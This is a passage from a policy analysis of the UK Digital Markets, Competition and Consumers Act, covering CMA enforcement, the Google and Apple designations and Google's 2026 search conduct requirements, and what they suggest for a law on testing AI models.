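Once a conduct requirement is in force, the firm must have a nominated officer responsible for monitoring compliance and co-operating with the CMA. Section 83 requires this person to be a senior manager too. Under section 84, the firm must then send the CMA regular compliance reports, at intervals that the CMA sets when it imposes the requirement. Each report covers:

- how far the nominated officer thinks the firm has complied
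- how the firm has complied and plans to continue doing so
- anything else about compliance that the CMA has asked for

The CMA can make the firm publish a report or a summary of it. If the booking site reported giving hotels thirty days' notice of every ranking change, a hotel that had received no notice could dispute the report. Publication would be a weaker check on an AI developer, since few outsiders know how an unreleased model behaves.

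The CMA can fine the nominated officer personally for failing, without a reasonable excuse, to prevent the firm from breaking its reporting duties. It cannot use this power to fine the officer because the firm broke the conduct requirement itself. This arrangement sensibly encourages accurate reports, because an officer who reports a serious breach is safer than one who lets the firm conceal it.

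### Investigating a suspected breach

The CMA can open a conduct investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a firm has broken a conduct requirement. It must tell the firm which requirement it suspects was broken and by what conduct, publish the notice, and consider the firm's response. It normally has six months to announce its findings. It can extend this once by up to three months for special reasons. It can also extend it for longer if someone's failure to provide information or attend an interview is preventing it from doing its job, so a firm can't escape simply by withholding evidence until time runs out.

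During the investigation, the CMA can interview people and enter business premises in the UK without a warrant. With a warrant from a court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal, it can use reasonable force to enter and can search the premises. Anyone who knows or suspects that an investigation is likely must not destroy relevant information without a reasonable excuse.

The investigation may end without a finding. The CMA can close it at any time, giving its reasons, and it must do so if the firm persuades it that the countervailing benefits exemption applies. The exemption has five conditions:

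- the conduct benefits users or potential users of the designated activity
- those benefits outweigh any harm to competition from the breach
- the benefits would be impossible without the conduct
- the conduct is proportionate to them
- it does not eliminate or prevent effective competition

Suppose the booking site had to give hotels thirty days' notice of ranking changes but altered its ranking overnight to remove a wave of fake listings. The site would have a good case for the exemption because advance notice would have helped the fraudsters, and the change benefited travellers and did little harm to genuine hotels.

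An exemption like this would be risky in a law on AI testing. A developer could argue that a new medical model would benefit patients so much that it was right to release it before finishing the tests. The CMA can compare benefits with harm to competition because it usually has evidence about both, but an AI regulator would have to compare known benefits with a danger that the missing tests were supposed to measure. A short emergency exemption, granted in advance, would be safer.

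### Commitments and orders

A firm under investigation can offer a commitment about its behaviour. If the CMA accepts it, the commitment is legally binding, with penalties for breaking it, and the CMA does not decide whether the behaviour broke the conduct requirement. The CMA can reopen the matter if the firm breaks the commitment, circumstances change materially, or the firm supplied incomplete, false or misleading information. Promises that a firm offers in place of a conduct requirement, as Apple and Google did for their app stores in 2026, do not necessarily have the same force.

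If the CMA finds a breach, it can make an enforcement order requiring the firm to stop, prevent a repeat, or deal with the damage. The booking site might have to restore demoted hotels to their old positions and check future changes before introducing them. If the site ignored the order, the CMA could impose a penalty and ask a court to enforce the order.

The CMA can also make an interim enforcement order before it finishes investigating, but only if it considers the order necessary to prevent significant damage to particular people, to stop conduct that could make its later action less effective, or to protect the public interest. The firm normally gets a chance to respond first, but the CMA can skip this step if the delay would substantially weaken the order.

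This power would probably matter more for AI than the final order. A six-month investigation could last longer than a model stays at the frontier, and an order at the end of it would come too late for an open-weight release. With an equivalent power, a regulator could pause the release while it checked whether the developer had run the required tests. It would still need to suspect a breach, so alarming results from a completed test would not be enough.

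For disputes over payment, the Act provides a final offer mechanism. The CMA can use it when a firm has broken an enforcement order by failing to agree fair payment terms and no other power would solve the problem in a reasonable time. Each side proposes terms, and the CMA must choose one of the proposals, normally within six months. If the booking site asked for 25% commission and a hotel offered 12%, the CMA could not settle on 18%, which gives each side a reason to make a moderate offer. Disputes over safety testing are rarely about price, and a regulator should not have to choose between its own test and a weaker one that the developer prefers.

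### Penalties

The size of a penalty depends on which duty the firm has broken. The maximum for a company is a share of its whole corporate group's worldwide turnover. The table shows these limits for a group with a turnover of £30 billion.

| Failure | Maximum in the Act | Maximum for the £30 billion group |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a conduct requirement | 10% of annual turnover | £3 billion |
| Breaking an enforcement order, a final offer order, a pro-competition order or a commitment under the Act | 10% of annual turnover, 5% of daily turnover for each day, or both | £3 billion plus about £4.1 million a day |
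| Refusing a required test, or giving the CMA false or misleading information | 1% of annual turnover, 5% of daily turnover for each day, or both | £300 million plus about £4.1 million a day |
| A named manager's or nominated officer's personal failure | £30,000, £15,000 a day, or both | The same, because turnover does not affect it |

The daily figure is 5% of about £82.2 million, which is £30 billion divided by 365. Daily penalties cannot start until the CMA has sent the firm a provisional penalty notice, and they normally stop when the firm complies. If the booking site belonged to this group and refused a test for 90 days after the notice, the maximum would be £300 million plus about £370 million in daily penalties, or about £670 million.

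These are ceilings, and the CMA must take account of its published penalties policy when setting a fine. It cannot fine a firm that had a reasonable excuse for breaking a conduct requirement or refusing a test. The difference between the 10% and 1% limits would matter in an AI law, because if a test counted only as a request for information, refusing it would carry a much lower maximum fixed penalty than breaking a conduct requirement. A developer about to release a valuable model might accept that penalty, particularly if it expected the results to be bad. Writing the test into the firm's conduct requirement would make refusal subject to the higher limit.

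Turnover is also a poor measure of how much harm an AI developer could do. A new company with £50 million in sales might train a very capable model with investors' money, yet a 10% limit would cap its penalty at £5 million. An AI law would need to set the maximum penalty at no less than a fixed sum in pounds, base the limit on the company's development spending, or include a power to stop the release.

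The Act also makes it a crime to destroy or falsify required information, to knowingly or recklessly mislead the CMA, or to obstruct its officers on business premises. Each offence carries up to two years in prison. These offences cover acts outside the UK only if the offender is a British national, habitually lives in the UK or is a body incorporated there. So an American engineer who falsified test results in San Francisco could not normally be prosecuted under the Act, although the CMA could still fine the company.

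People harmed by a breach can bring their own claims. A hotel that lost bookings because the site broke a conduct requirement could sue for damages or ask for an injunction. Once a CMA finding of a breach became final, the court would have to accept it, and the hotel would only have to prove its loss and that the breach caused it. That might be difficult in an AI case. A hospital hit by a cyberattack would have to show that the attackers used a particular model and that the missing test would have prevented the harm.

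Anyone with a sufficient interest can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review most CMA decisions under the regime. The Tribunal applies judicial review principles, which concern whether a decision was lawful, and the decision stays in force unless the Tribunal directs otherwise. Penalties can be appealed under a separate procedure, and the Tribunal can cancel or reduce them.

### Enforcement by December 2026

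There is no clear evidence that the CMA had opened a conduct investigation or imposed a penalty under Part 1 by early December 2026. The first conduct requirements dated only from that year, so firms had had little time to breach them. The CMA was also still deciding which firms to cover. According to its *Proposed decision* (2026), updated on 2 December, it had until 13 February 2027 to decide whether to designate Microsoft for its business software.

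The CMA has punished companies under the Act's separate consumer protection powers, which do not depend on designation. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports fines of more than £11.8 million since April 2026 and orders for over £2.3 million in redress. The fines show that the CMA is willing to penalise companies, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a dispute with a technology company over a rule written for that company alone.

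### The Competition Reform Bill

The King's Speech of May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill, but not the AI bill some had hoped for. *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (UK government, 2026) described changes to CMA decision-making, market reviews and merger control. They listed no changes to the CMA's powers over designated firms, so the test power, the enforcement process and the penalty limits would apparently stay the same. In July, the law firm Mishcon de Reya still described the Bill as one the government intended to introduce.

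The Bill could, however, make tests like those in section 69 much more common. In January, the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* proposed stronger powers for the CMA to investigate algorithms in its ordinary competition and consumer work. Osborne Clarke said this would bring the CMA's powers there into line with those in the digital markets regime. The summary published with the King's Speech left the proposal out, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead further* warned against concluding that ministers had dropped it.

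Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* called the extension "disproportionately intrusive" and objected to companies having to simulate outputs, change how their services appear to users and perform tests. The consumer group Which? strongly supported the extension in *DBT's consultation on refining our competition regime*. The CMA supported "the vast majority" of the wider package in its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation Response*.

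Cleary Gottlieb's objection has some force for A/B tests, which change what real customers see and may reduce the company's sales. It is weaker for simulated searches, which customers never notice and which can provide information that documents don't contain. Most tests of an unreleased AI model would resemble the simulations, because the model would have no customers yet, but they would still use staff time and computing power and expose commercially sensitive information.

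Even if ministers kept the proposal, the CMA could use the wider power only for competition and consumer protection, so it would probably not cover tests for dangerous capabilities.

Independent panels now decide the CMA's most complex merger cases. Under the Bill, sub-committees of the CMA's board would take over, following the model already used for digital markets, according to Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*. Under the DMCC Act, a board committee that designates a firm, imposes a requirement or sets a penalty must draw at least half its members from the board's non-staff members or the CMA's panel.

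Norton Rose Fulbright reported concerns that this model could make merger decisions more open to political influence, or make them appear so. Ministers had replaced the CMA's chair in 2025 while pressing the regulator to do more for growth. The government has promised to safeguard the CMA's independence. An AI testing regulator would need similar protection, because its decisions about a single developer could affect a large investment that ministers were trying to attract.

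## The 2025 designations of Google and Apple

The CMA opened its first investigation under the new regime on 14 January 2025, two weeks after its powers took effect. It made three designations in October: Google in general search on 10 October, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms on 22 October.

When the CMA designated Google and Apple in 2025, it did not accuse either company of breaking the law or impose any duties on them. Its final decision on search, *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), left new rules for later, and the first conduct requirements followed in 2026.

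The hardest part of the search decision was choosing which of Google's AI products to include. A law on AI testing would raise the same problem.

### Google in general search

The CMA grouped general search and search advertising as one activity. General search is a service that searches the web, and other sources if needed, and returns information "on any subject". Search advertising is a service for advertising to people who use general search. The two belong together because the adverts pay for the free searches.

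The words "on any subject" distinguish Google Search from specialised services such as Skyscanner, which covers only travel. They also mean that the designation covers the search box Google offers website owners if the owner sets it to search the whole web, but not if it searches only the owner's site, as the box on gov.uk does.

Google wanted the description of the activity limited to services whose "primary purpose" was to search the web, to make clear which products future rules could cover. The CMA refused because it had already described the activity's overall purpose and listed the products it covered. The refusal also left the CMA more room to include other products later. Google's wording would have made it hard to include an assistant that people used mainly for writing, even if it replaced many searches.

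The evidence of Google's market power in search was strong. Google had handled more than 90% of British queries to traditional search engines for at least fifteen years, and Bing, its largest rival, had less than 5%. More than 200,000 advertisers spent over £10 billion on Google's search adverts in 2024. The CMA estimated that Google's British search business earned at least £3 billion to £4 billion above a normal return on capital that year.

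Rivals found it hard to grow because a web index is expensive to build and Google learns from far more searches and clicks than anyone else. Google also owns Android and Chrome, through which many people search, and pays Apple to make Google the default on Apple devices. These advantages reinforce each other because more users attract more advertisers, whose money helps Google improve its results and pay for default positions.

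Google replied that people could find information in many other ways, including on social media. The CMA found that social media platforms and specialised sites such as Amazon and Booking.com could replace Google only for some queries. TikTok told the CMA that it was not a meaningful constraint on Google Search. The specialised sites that the CMA contacted received, on average, 30–40% of their traffic from Google, so many of them depended on Google even as they competed with it.

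Google also argued that "substantial" market power must mean at least as much power as dominance, the test in ordinary competition law. The CMA answered that Parliament had created a separate test that did not mention dominance. Google then accused the CMA of reversing the burden of proof by treating its present power as entrenched unless there was clear and convincing evidence of change. The CMA denied making any presumption and said it had judged all the evidence on the balance of probabilities. That may be right in law, but Google had a point about the practical effect, because after fifteen years of stable market shares only a very large change, most obviously from AI, could have prevented designation.

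### AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini

By the time of the decision, Google offered generative AI search to UK users in three main forms. AI Overviews are short AI-written answers on the ordinary results page. AI Mode is a tab in Google Search where people can ask longer questions and follow-up questions. Gemini is an assistant with its own app and website, which people also use to write, code and control devices. The CMA included AI Overviews and AI Mode in the designation but left out the Gemini assistant.

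AI Overviews and AI Mode were easy to classify. Both are built into Google Search, Google agreed that they belonged there, and nobody who responded to the consultations asked the CMA to exclude them. In June 2025, the CMA proposed to include AI Mode, which Google did not launch in the UK until the following month.

When the investigation began, the CMA proposed to cover Google's Gemini assistant whenever it used Google's search infrastructure. It changed its mind after Google explained how this worked. For a minority of prompts, Gemini writes a query and sends it to Google Search, which finds and ranks results in the usual way. Gemini then uses those results, along with other information, to generate its own answer, a process Google calls "grounding". The CMA concluded that Gemini was acting as a user of Google Search, and that this did not make the assistant a search service. The designation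 still covered the results that Google Search supplied to Gemini.

The CMA also examined how people used AI assistants. In a survey it commissioned, between 5% and 9% of consumers used them frequently or most often to find a product, a simple fact or a particular website, and 17% did so for more complex information. In separate research with people who already used assistants, some moved from searching to writing without noticing the difference. Someone might ask for a CV template and then get help filling it in. All the participants still used search engines, sometimes to check what the assistant had told them. Excluding business users, Gemini received less than 1% as many queries as Google Search. The CMA called the evidence mixed and left Gemini out of the designation for the time being.

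Many publishers disagreed with the CMA's exclusion of Gemini. Guardian Media Group asked the CMA to reconsider, while Which? supported the exclusion. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025) objected to treating Gemini as an ordinary user of Google Search. The institute also warned that Google could easily change several of the factors behind the exclusion. Google had emphasised that Gemini had its own branding, app and subscription, all of which Google controls.

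The objection about ordinary users is persuasive, partly because of the CMA's own assessment of Google's market power. In the same decision, the CMA pointed out that Gemini could benefit from access to Google Search and Android in ways that rival assistants could not. With privileged access to Google Search, Gemini hardly seems an ordinary user.

The CMA left Gemini out of Google's designation but could still stop Google from using search to favour the assistant unfairly. Google argued that rules affecting an excluded product would defeat the purpose of designation, but the CMA rejected this argument.

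The CMA also promised to consult the public before adding Gemini, although the Act did not require it to consult. It said it might look at how much people used Gemini for search, how its uses were changing, and how closely its technology was connected to Google Search. Google wanted the CMA to reopen the question only if the key facts changed, for instance if Gemini shared Google Search's branding and became the leading AI assistant. The CMA would not commit to particular factors, and Gemini could become part of Google's search service without overtaking ChatGPT.

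Even after a consultation, the CMA could extend Google's search designation to Gemini only where Gemini is used for search or search advertising. The CMA would need a new investigation to cover AI assistants in general, because that would be a different activity.

### Forecasting five years of AI search

The CMA had to judge whether Google's power would last until at least 2030, at a time when ChatGPT was attracting users quickly. It collected figures from the companies and compared AI assistants with Google Search in several ways. It published many of the results as ranges to protect confidential information.

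| Measure | Result in the UK |
|---|---|
| All queries to ChatGPT, for any purpose | 10–15% of Google Search's volume in June 2025, up from 0–5% in December 2024 |
| Queries that AI assistants answered with the help of web search | 0–5% of Google Search's volume between September 2024 and June 2025 |
| Google searches that displayed an AI Overview | More than all the queries that ChatGPT received |

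ChatGPT at least doubled in size relative to Google Search within six months when measured by all queries, but AI assistants were still very small when measured only by queries that use web search. The CMA gave more weight to the narrower figure because those queries are the most likely to replace a Google search. This probably understated the competition, because a chatbot can answer a question such as the capital of Peru without searching the web, and the person asking might otherwise have used Google.

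The number of AI Overviews is weaker evidence of what people prefer, because Google decides when to show one. It does show how quickly Google can put a new product in front of its existing users.

Other evidence suggested that competition was growing. The share of ChatGPT queries that used web search rose from 1–2% in September 2024 to 5–10% in June 2025. OpenAI and Perplexity, which makes an AI search service, told the CMA that they competed with Google's search products, though Anthropic and Mistral said they did not. In the American case over Google's search monopoly, an Apple executive linked a fall in Google searches through the Safari browser to the growth of AI assistants.

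The CMA still concluded that no foreseeable change was likely to eliminate Google's substantial market power by 2030. Like older rivals, AI companies would need indexes, data and ways to reach users, and it was unclear how they would make money from search. Google could add AI to a service people already used, while competitors had to persuade them to switch. The CMA reviewed eleven investor reports, and seven suggested that Google was well placed to respond.

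Google called this assessment incomplete and said the CMA should have looked more closely at the assistants' growth and the investment in them. The CMA replied that it had considered both. Some of the companies Google named, including Mistral, did not appear to be competing with its search engine. For a company like OpenAI, whose products have many uses, total funding was weak evidence of its future in search.

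The forecast was reasonable because Google could lose much of its 90% market share and still have substantial power. The CMA was uncertain about the future of AI search, but this favoured designation because unclear evidence of change was not enough to outweigh the power Google already had. A testing law could treat uncertainty the same way, by letting a regulator designate a developer because of what its models can do now and end the designation if the developer falls behind.

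### The boundary since October 2025

The CMA had been preparing to require Google to offer people a choice of search services on Android phones and in Chrome. On 23 September 2026, the CMA (2026) published a revised proposal that would allow some AI assistants to appear among the options. Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android, Chrome search choice* reports that the CMA cited "rapid developments" in how people search, including the use of ChatGPT and Perplexity instead of search engines.

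Google opposed the plan to include AI assistants on search choice screens, while OpenAI supported wider eligibility, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). On 5 November, the CMA was still considering the responses, Wraight reported in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (2026).

The proposal would not add Gemini to the designation, and the CMA does not appear to have begun the consultation it promised on doing so. Excluding Gemini while putting ChatGPT on a choice screen is legally consistent, because the 2025 decision left open whether other companies' assistants provided general search. But the proposal makes Gemini's exclusion harder to defend, because if ChatGPT is enough like a search engine to appear beside Bing, Gemini may be too.

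### Apple and Google in mobile platforms

The CMA designated Apple for its "mobile platform", which combines four activities: a smartphone operating system, a tablet operating system, app distribution, and a browser with the engine that displays web pages. The CMA grouped them because they work together to connect people with apps and websites. The CMA's *Notice under section 14(2) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* lists the products, including iOS, iPadOS, the App Store, Safari and its engine, WebKit. The designation doesn't cover iPhones and iPads themselves or the content people reach through them.

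Google's mobile designation follows the same pattern as Apple's. According to the CMA's *Google's mobile platform*, it covers operating systems, app distribution, and a browser and browser engine. Android and Chrome are the best-known products. Both mobile designations run from 23 October 2025 to 22 October 2030. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google's Mobile Platform for Five Years*, published in November 2026, gives the same dates.

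The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Apple's mobile platform* (2025) found that Apple's platform had 50–60% of the British market and Google's had 40–50%. Few people switched between them or seriously considered it. App developers therefore had to deal with Apple to reach its customers. Apple did not allow rival app stores or browser engines on its mobile devices, and Safari had a far stronger position than the other browsers it allowed. A new platform would struggle to attract users without apps, or developers without users. Apple had also made high profits worldwide for at least ten years.

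The CMA accepted that Apple and Google compete, but found that Google put only limited pressure on Apple to please phone users and even less to please app developers. For example, a bank cannot replace its iPhone app with an Android app, because its iPhone customers could not use it. The CMA also found that a revenue-sharing agreement between the two companies weakened competition between them. In its earlier search decision, it had cited Google's payments to Apple as one reason other search engines struggled to reach people.

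The CMA also considered AI in Apple's case and found no foreseeable development likely to remove Apple's market power within five years. It warned against judging each part of the platform separately, because Apple's strength came from how the parts supported one another.

The CMA investigated Apple and Google separately and published a decision on each, though it announced both designations on the same day. Under the DMCC Act, it assesses a firm's power in the activity as that firm carries it out, so two rivals can each have substantial power over the people and businesses that depend on them. The CMA therefore did not have to decide which company led the market or show that they were acting together.

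The two businesses also differ in ways that affect which rules would be useful. Apple makes the devices that run its platform, whereas Google's platform also runs on devices from other manufacturers, such as Samsung. Android allows rival app stores, which Apple banned, so a rule against such bans would change much more for Apple. An AI regulator could similarly designate two leading developers without ranking them, then write stricter rules on open-weight releases for the one that publishes its models.

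There is little sign of a court challenge to any of the designations. The CMA's case page for the search investigation, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, records none in the months after the decision. Google raised its opposition to AI assistants on choice screens in a consultation response. If Apple or Google did go to court, that did not stop the CMA from imposing requirements on Google's search business or securing app store commitments from both companies in 2026.

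### When a new product falls outside the description

Google's search designation covers AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, although the two use similar technology. When Google announced AI Mode in March 2025, it said that the feature used Gemini 2.0, a model from the family behind the assistant. The CMA could sensibly include one and exclude the other because it was regulating a search service. The distinction would make little sense for a regulator concerned with dangerous capabilities, because a model that can break into computer networks has that ability whether people reach it through a search page or a separate app.

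Suppose a regulator designated a developer for providing a public chatbot and required tests of each new model behind it. The developer might build an agent that finds flaws in software, sell it only to security companies, and use it on its own systems. The agent could be more dangerous than the chatbot, yet the designation would not cover it. Under a law modelled on the DMCC Act, the regulator could revise the designation only if the activity remained substantially the same. Otherwise it would need another investigation, which could take nine months, and the developer might release several models in that time.

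A description based on developing general-purpose AI models, including those for internal use, would cover both the chatbot and the agent. It would also cover many harmless models, so the regulator would still need a way to choose which ones to test. An AI designation could usefully follow the Apple notice, which describes the activity in general terms and lists the current products in an annex that the CMA can update during the designation. An AI law could also require firms to tell the regulator about a new model before using it widely, since outsiders may not know that it exists.

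The Knight Georgetown Institute's warning also applies here. A developer can very quickly change a product's name, its price or the app it appears in, so whether the product needs testing should not depend on any of these. The model's capabilities are a better guide, although the regulator may need a short initial test to identify them.

A testing law would also be safer if it covered doubtful models at first and gave developers a quick way to show that theirs should be left out. The CMA did the opposite with Gemini, leaving it out of Google's designation because the evidence was mixed. The CMA can reconsider, and if it was wrong, later rules could still help the publishers and rival companies that may suffer in the meantime. But a regulator that wrongly left out an open-weight model could not undo its release.

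## Google's search requirements and the app store commitments of 2026

On 28 January 2026, the CMA published drafts of the first four conduct requirements under the DMCC Act, all for Google's search business. They covered publishers' content, the ranking of search results, the transfer of people's search data to other companies, and choice screens, where people pick a search engine. The CMA (2026) gave everyone four weeks to respond. It imposed the publisher requirement on 3 June and the requirements on ranking and data on 17 June, and it started a second consultation on choice screens in September. For Apple's and Google's app stores, it accepted commitments instead of imposing requirements.

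### Why publishers wanted a new control

Google uses a crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their content. Publishers tolerated this because Google Search sent them readers. Google now uses the same copies for AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini assistant, which can answer a question without sending the reader to another site. A newspaper that blocks the crawler keeps its pages out of these products but also disappears from Google Search. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) on the publisher requirement, Google supplied 37% of online referrals to a group of news publishers, more than all other outside sources combined.

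Google already offered publishers some controls, but none solved the problem. A setting called "nosnippet" kept a page out of AI Overviews but also removed the short description below its link in ordinary results. Google research published in 2019 had found that a similar loss of detail cut traffic by 45%. Another setting, Google-Extended, let publishers keep their content out of Gemini, but they could not tell which other Google products it covered. The CMA also cited a randomised internal Google experiment in which publishers' sites received fewer clicks when an AI Overview appeared. The CMA kept the size of the fall confidential.

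### The publisher requirement, clause by clause

The binding text in the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* has nine paragraphs and fills less than three pages. Paragraph 1 defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a small business with a website has the same rights as the BBC. Paragraph 2 limits most of the duties to AI output that Google shows to people in the UK. For example, they apply when Google shows a UK user an answer based on a French newspaper's work, but not when it shows the same answer to a user in France.

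The main duty, in paragraph 3, requires Google to give publishers effective controls over training, in which a model learns from their content, and over grounding, in which a model draws on a page while answering a question. The controls must cover the AI features in Google Search and Google's other AI services, including Gemini. The CMA had left Gemini out of the 2025 designation but could still include it here because Google gathers the content with its search crawler.

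Paragraph 4 lets publishers withhold content from grounding in search by directory (a section of a site) or by individual page. A newspaper could keep its investigations out of AI answers and leave its recipes in. Under paragraph 5, Google must update the controls as its AI services change and must not get around a publisher's choice by acquiring the same content elsewhere.

Paragraphs 6 and 7 require Google to explain how it uses publishers' content and what each control does, and to give each publisher detailed figures on how people respond to its content in AI search features. Paragraph 8 requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, with a clear way for the reader to reach the source. Google must also explain how it measures the accuracy of its AI answers. Paragraph 9 forbids Google to penalise publishers that use the controls, for instance by moving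 them down the ordinary search results. The geographical limit in paragraph 2 does not apply to this ban, so Google cannot penalise a publisher in Germany for a choice it made in Britain.

The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* list the figures Google should provide, including how often a publisher's content appeared and the percentage of people who clicked through. Google may leave commercial information out of its public explanations if disclosure might significantly harm its business, but it must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. An AI testing law could use a similar arrangement for results that are too dangerous to publish.

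Under the notes, Google should not knowingly pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open-source datasets containing the same material if their makers obtained it legally. Many publishers asked the CMA to close this loophole. The CMA declined because anyone can use such datasets. That is reasonable for a rule about Google's advantages in search, but it means opting out gives publishers less control than they might expect.

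### What changed between January and June

The CMA held online discussions with publishers and other businesses in February and kept negotiating the details with Google after the consultation closed. The final text differs from the draft in several ways.

| Subject | January draft | June text |
|---|---|---|
| Training the models behind AI search features | No control for publishers | A control that includes fine-tuning |
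| Choice by directory and page | In the interpretative notes | In the requirement itself |
| New AI services | Controls extend to them as Google releases them | Controls extend to them as Google develops and releases them |
| Attribution | "Sufficient" | Clear and accurate, with a clear way to reach the source |
| Accuracy of AI answers | Google provides measurements | Google explains how it ensures and measures accuracy |
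| Publishers that opt out | Google must not display their content differently in ordinary results | Google must not seek to penalise them |

The most important change concerned fine-tuning, extra training that adapts a general model to a narrower task such as writing search answers. Publishers warned that if the controls covered only grounding, Google could use their articles for fine-tuning instead. Google objected that it used some of the same models to rank ordinary results, so a control might make it worse at judging the relevance of a publisher's pages. It later confirmed that it could keep withheld content out of the fine-tuning of models used only for AI answers. It also did not expect to need an additional control to do this, according to the CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

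The CMA kept questioning Google and found that the company's objection was much narrower than it first seemed, which is good evidence for the participative approach. An AI developer might similarly tell a regulator that a test is impossible when it would only be inconvenient.

When a publisher opts out, Google does not have to remove content that is already in a model, because Google said this was not feasible. A publisher that waits to opt out therefore gets less protection. The CMA extended the controls to services that Google is still developing because controls that began at release would come after the training.

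Some of the revisions helped Google. The January draft banned Google from displaying a publisher's content any differently in ordinary results after the publisher opted out. The final notes focus on changes intended to disadvantage that publisher, and they acknowledge that Google cannot control every indirect effect on its rankings. Intent is harder to prove than a difference in display, so this may be a loss for publishers, although the new ban on retaliation is broader in other ways.

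### Time, feasibility and cost

The requirement came into force on 3 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it, except for page-level control, which starts on 3 March 2027. A few publishers had argued that six months was too long because Google could build on controls it already had. Google said that it could introduce most of the new control in that time but needed nine months for the page-level part. The CMA accepted this and set a later date for that part, so it did not delay the rest.

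Google had at first opposed page-level controls altogether, arguing that they would force it to crawl sites constantly, at a high cost to itself and to publishers. Two publishers answered that Google could add a tag to each page, as it already did for other purposes. The CMA found no evidence that the controls would require more crawling.

Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI instead, so that a site could block one and admit the other. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as better controls but would cost far more. Some publishers pointed out that Google already ran several crawlers, but the CMA replied that these worked on a much smaller scale than the main one. The CMA also calculated that small costs for each publisher would add up across the enormous number of sites in Google's index.

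The CMA relied partly on Google's own estimates of the cost of separate crawlers, using them as a rough guide to scale. Some publishers doubted the figures, but outsiders had little to replace them with. An AI regulator would often depend on a developer in the same way for the cost of a test. AISI would have an advantage because it runs tests itself and has some idea of how much time and computing power they need.

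The CMA made an illustrative calculation of the benefits and concluded that they were potentially very large but hard to measure precisely. Google argued that the CMA had overestimated how much traffic Google sent to news publishers. The CMA answered that any error was probably smaller than the benefits it had left out of the calculation, so it did not collect more evidence. This answer is weak because nobody had measured those other benefits either. In March, Google had announced that it was already developing a way for sites to opt out of AI search features, so the cost was apparently low. The weakness therefore mattered little in this case, but an expensive AI test would need better evidence of its benefits.

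Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reported that Google would introduce its new controls worldwide, although the CMA had required them only for answers shown in the UK. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who worries, as Reynolds did about AI, that a British rule would lead companies to withdraw products from the country. But these controls were easy to extend, and Google was already building them. A developer facing a test that might delay its product would have more reason to launch in the UK last.

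### Checking that Google complies

The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* (2026) gave Google one month to name the manager responsible for compliance and submit a written plan. Google's first report covers the six months to 3 December 2026 and is due on 3 January 2027. The second is due in July 2027, and Google must then report annually.

Each report must explain how the controls work, how many publishers use them, and what new AI services Google has developed or released. Google must also describe how it checks that the controls work as promised, for example through adversarial testing, in which staff deliberately try to make a system fail. The responsible manager must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to ensure the report is complete and accurate. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary.

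Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start. Google called this inefficient and disproportionate, and the CMA decided that Google's plan and reports would be enough for now. The CMA can still appoint an outside expert if it has concerns.

That decision is easier to defend for some parts of the requirement than for others. A newspaper can catch some breaches itself by searching for its own articles and checking whether they appear in an AI Overview, but it cannot see whether Google used an article to train a model. An AI safety regulator would usually be unable to see breaches from the outside either, so it would have a much stronger case for independent checks from the beginning.

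### What publishers and Google still dispute

The publishers' main complaint is that a right to opt out may not help them much. AI Overviews appear so prominently that a newspaper may feel unable to leave them, especially if its rivals stay. Google can often answer the same question from another site, so one newspaper's refusal puts little pressure on it to pay. Publishers also wanted to opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. Without that choice, a newspaper that needs to appear in one must accept the other.

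Google said the two features were becoming a single experience. The CMA thought separate controls could work but might make the system too complicated, and it saw no evidence that publishers needed them. It also rejected a dedicated complaints process for wrongly attributed content, because Google might have to handle complaints from a large share of the web. It acknowledged the publishers' concerns about payment and promised to bring forward work on fair terms if the new controls were not enough. The publishers are probably right that the controls alone won't get many of them paid, but the data in Google's reports should help the CMA decide whether to go further.

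Google's broadest objection was that the rule could restrict it more heavily than its AI rivals. OpenAI, for instance, has no equivalent duty to publishers under the DMCC Act. The CMA replied that the problem came from Google's power in search, which its rivals do not have. It accepted part of the argument, however, and removed the measurements of accuracy from the notes, because publishers would have had nothing to compare them with and disclosing them could have put Google at a disadvantage. Unequal treatment is easier to justify for a company with more than 90% of a market than for one of several AI developers with similar models.

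### Fair ranking

Businesses had told the CMA that Google changed its rankings without enough notice and that they had no effective way to object, according to SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK*, published by the Society for Computers and Law. The requirement of 17 June addresses each of these complaints. As the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) sets out, Google must:

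- rank organic results, the ones nobody pays for, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria
- explain how it ranks them and give sufficient notice of material changes
- let publishers raise concerns effectively about such changes and about manual actions, in which Google's staff penalise a particular site

These duties also cover AI features such as AI Overviews, but the ranking standard does not apply to adverts.

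"Objective and non-discriminatory" is a general standard that does not specify how much weight Google should give a page's age or speed. This is sensible, because Google changes its ranking system often, and a detailed formula would soon be out of date and could help spammers. The CMA instead relies on interpretative notes. Google can depart from these if it shows that it still complies.

The duty to give notice is more precise. Google does not have to announce every small adjustment, only material changes, which the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* defines as either "actionable" or "significant and explainable". A change is actionable if publishers can do something to avoid or reduce its effect on their ranking. For example, if Google began to favour pages that load quickly, a shop could make its site faster, so it should hear about the change in time to do so.

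A testing law could similarly combine a general standard with notes. The standard might require a developer to test each new model thoroughly for its ability to attack computer networks, while the notes describe tests that would currently be good enough. A developer could use a different test if it proved that the test was at least as good. The regulator would then have to distinguish better tests from easier ones, which would be difficult.

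### Data portability

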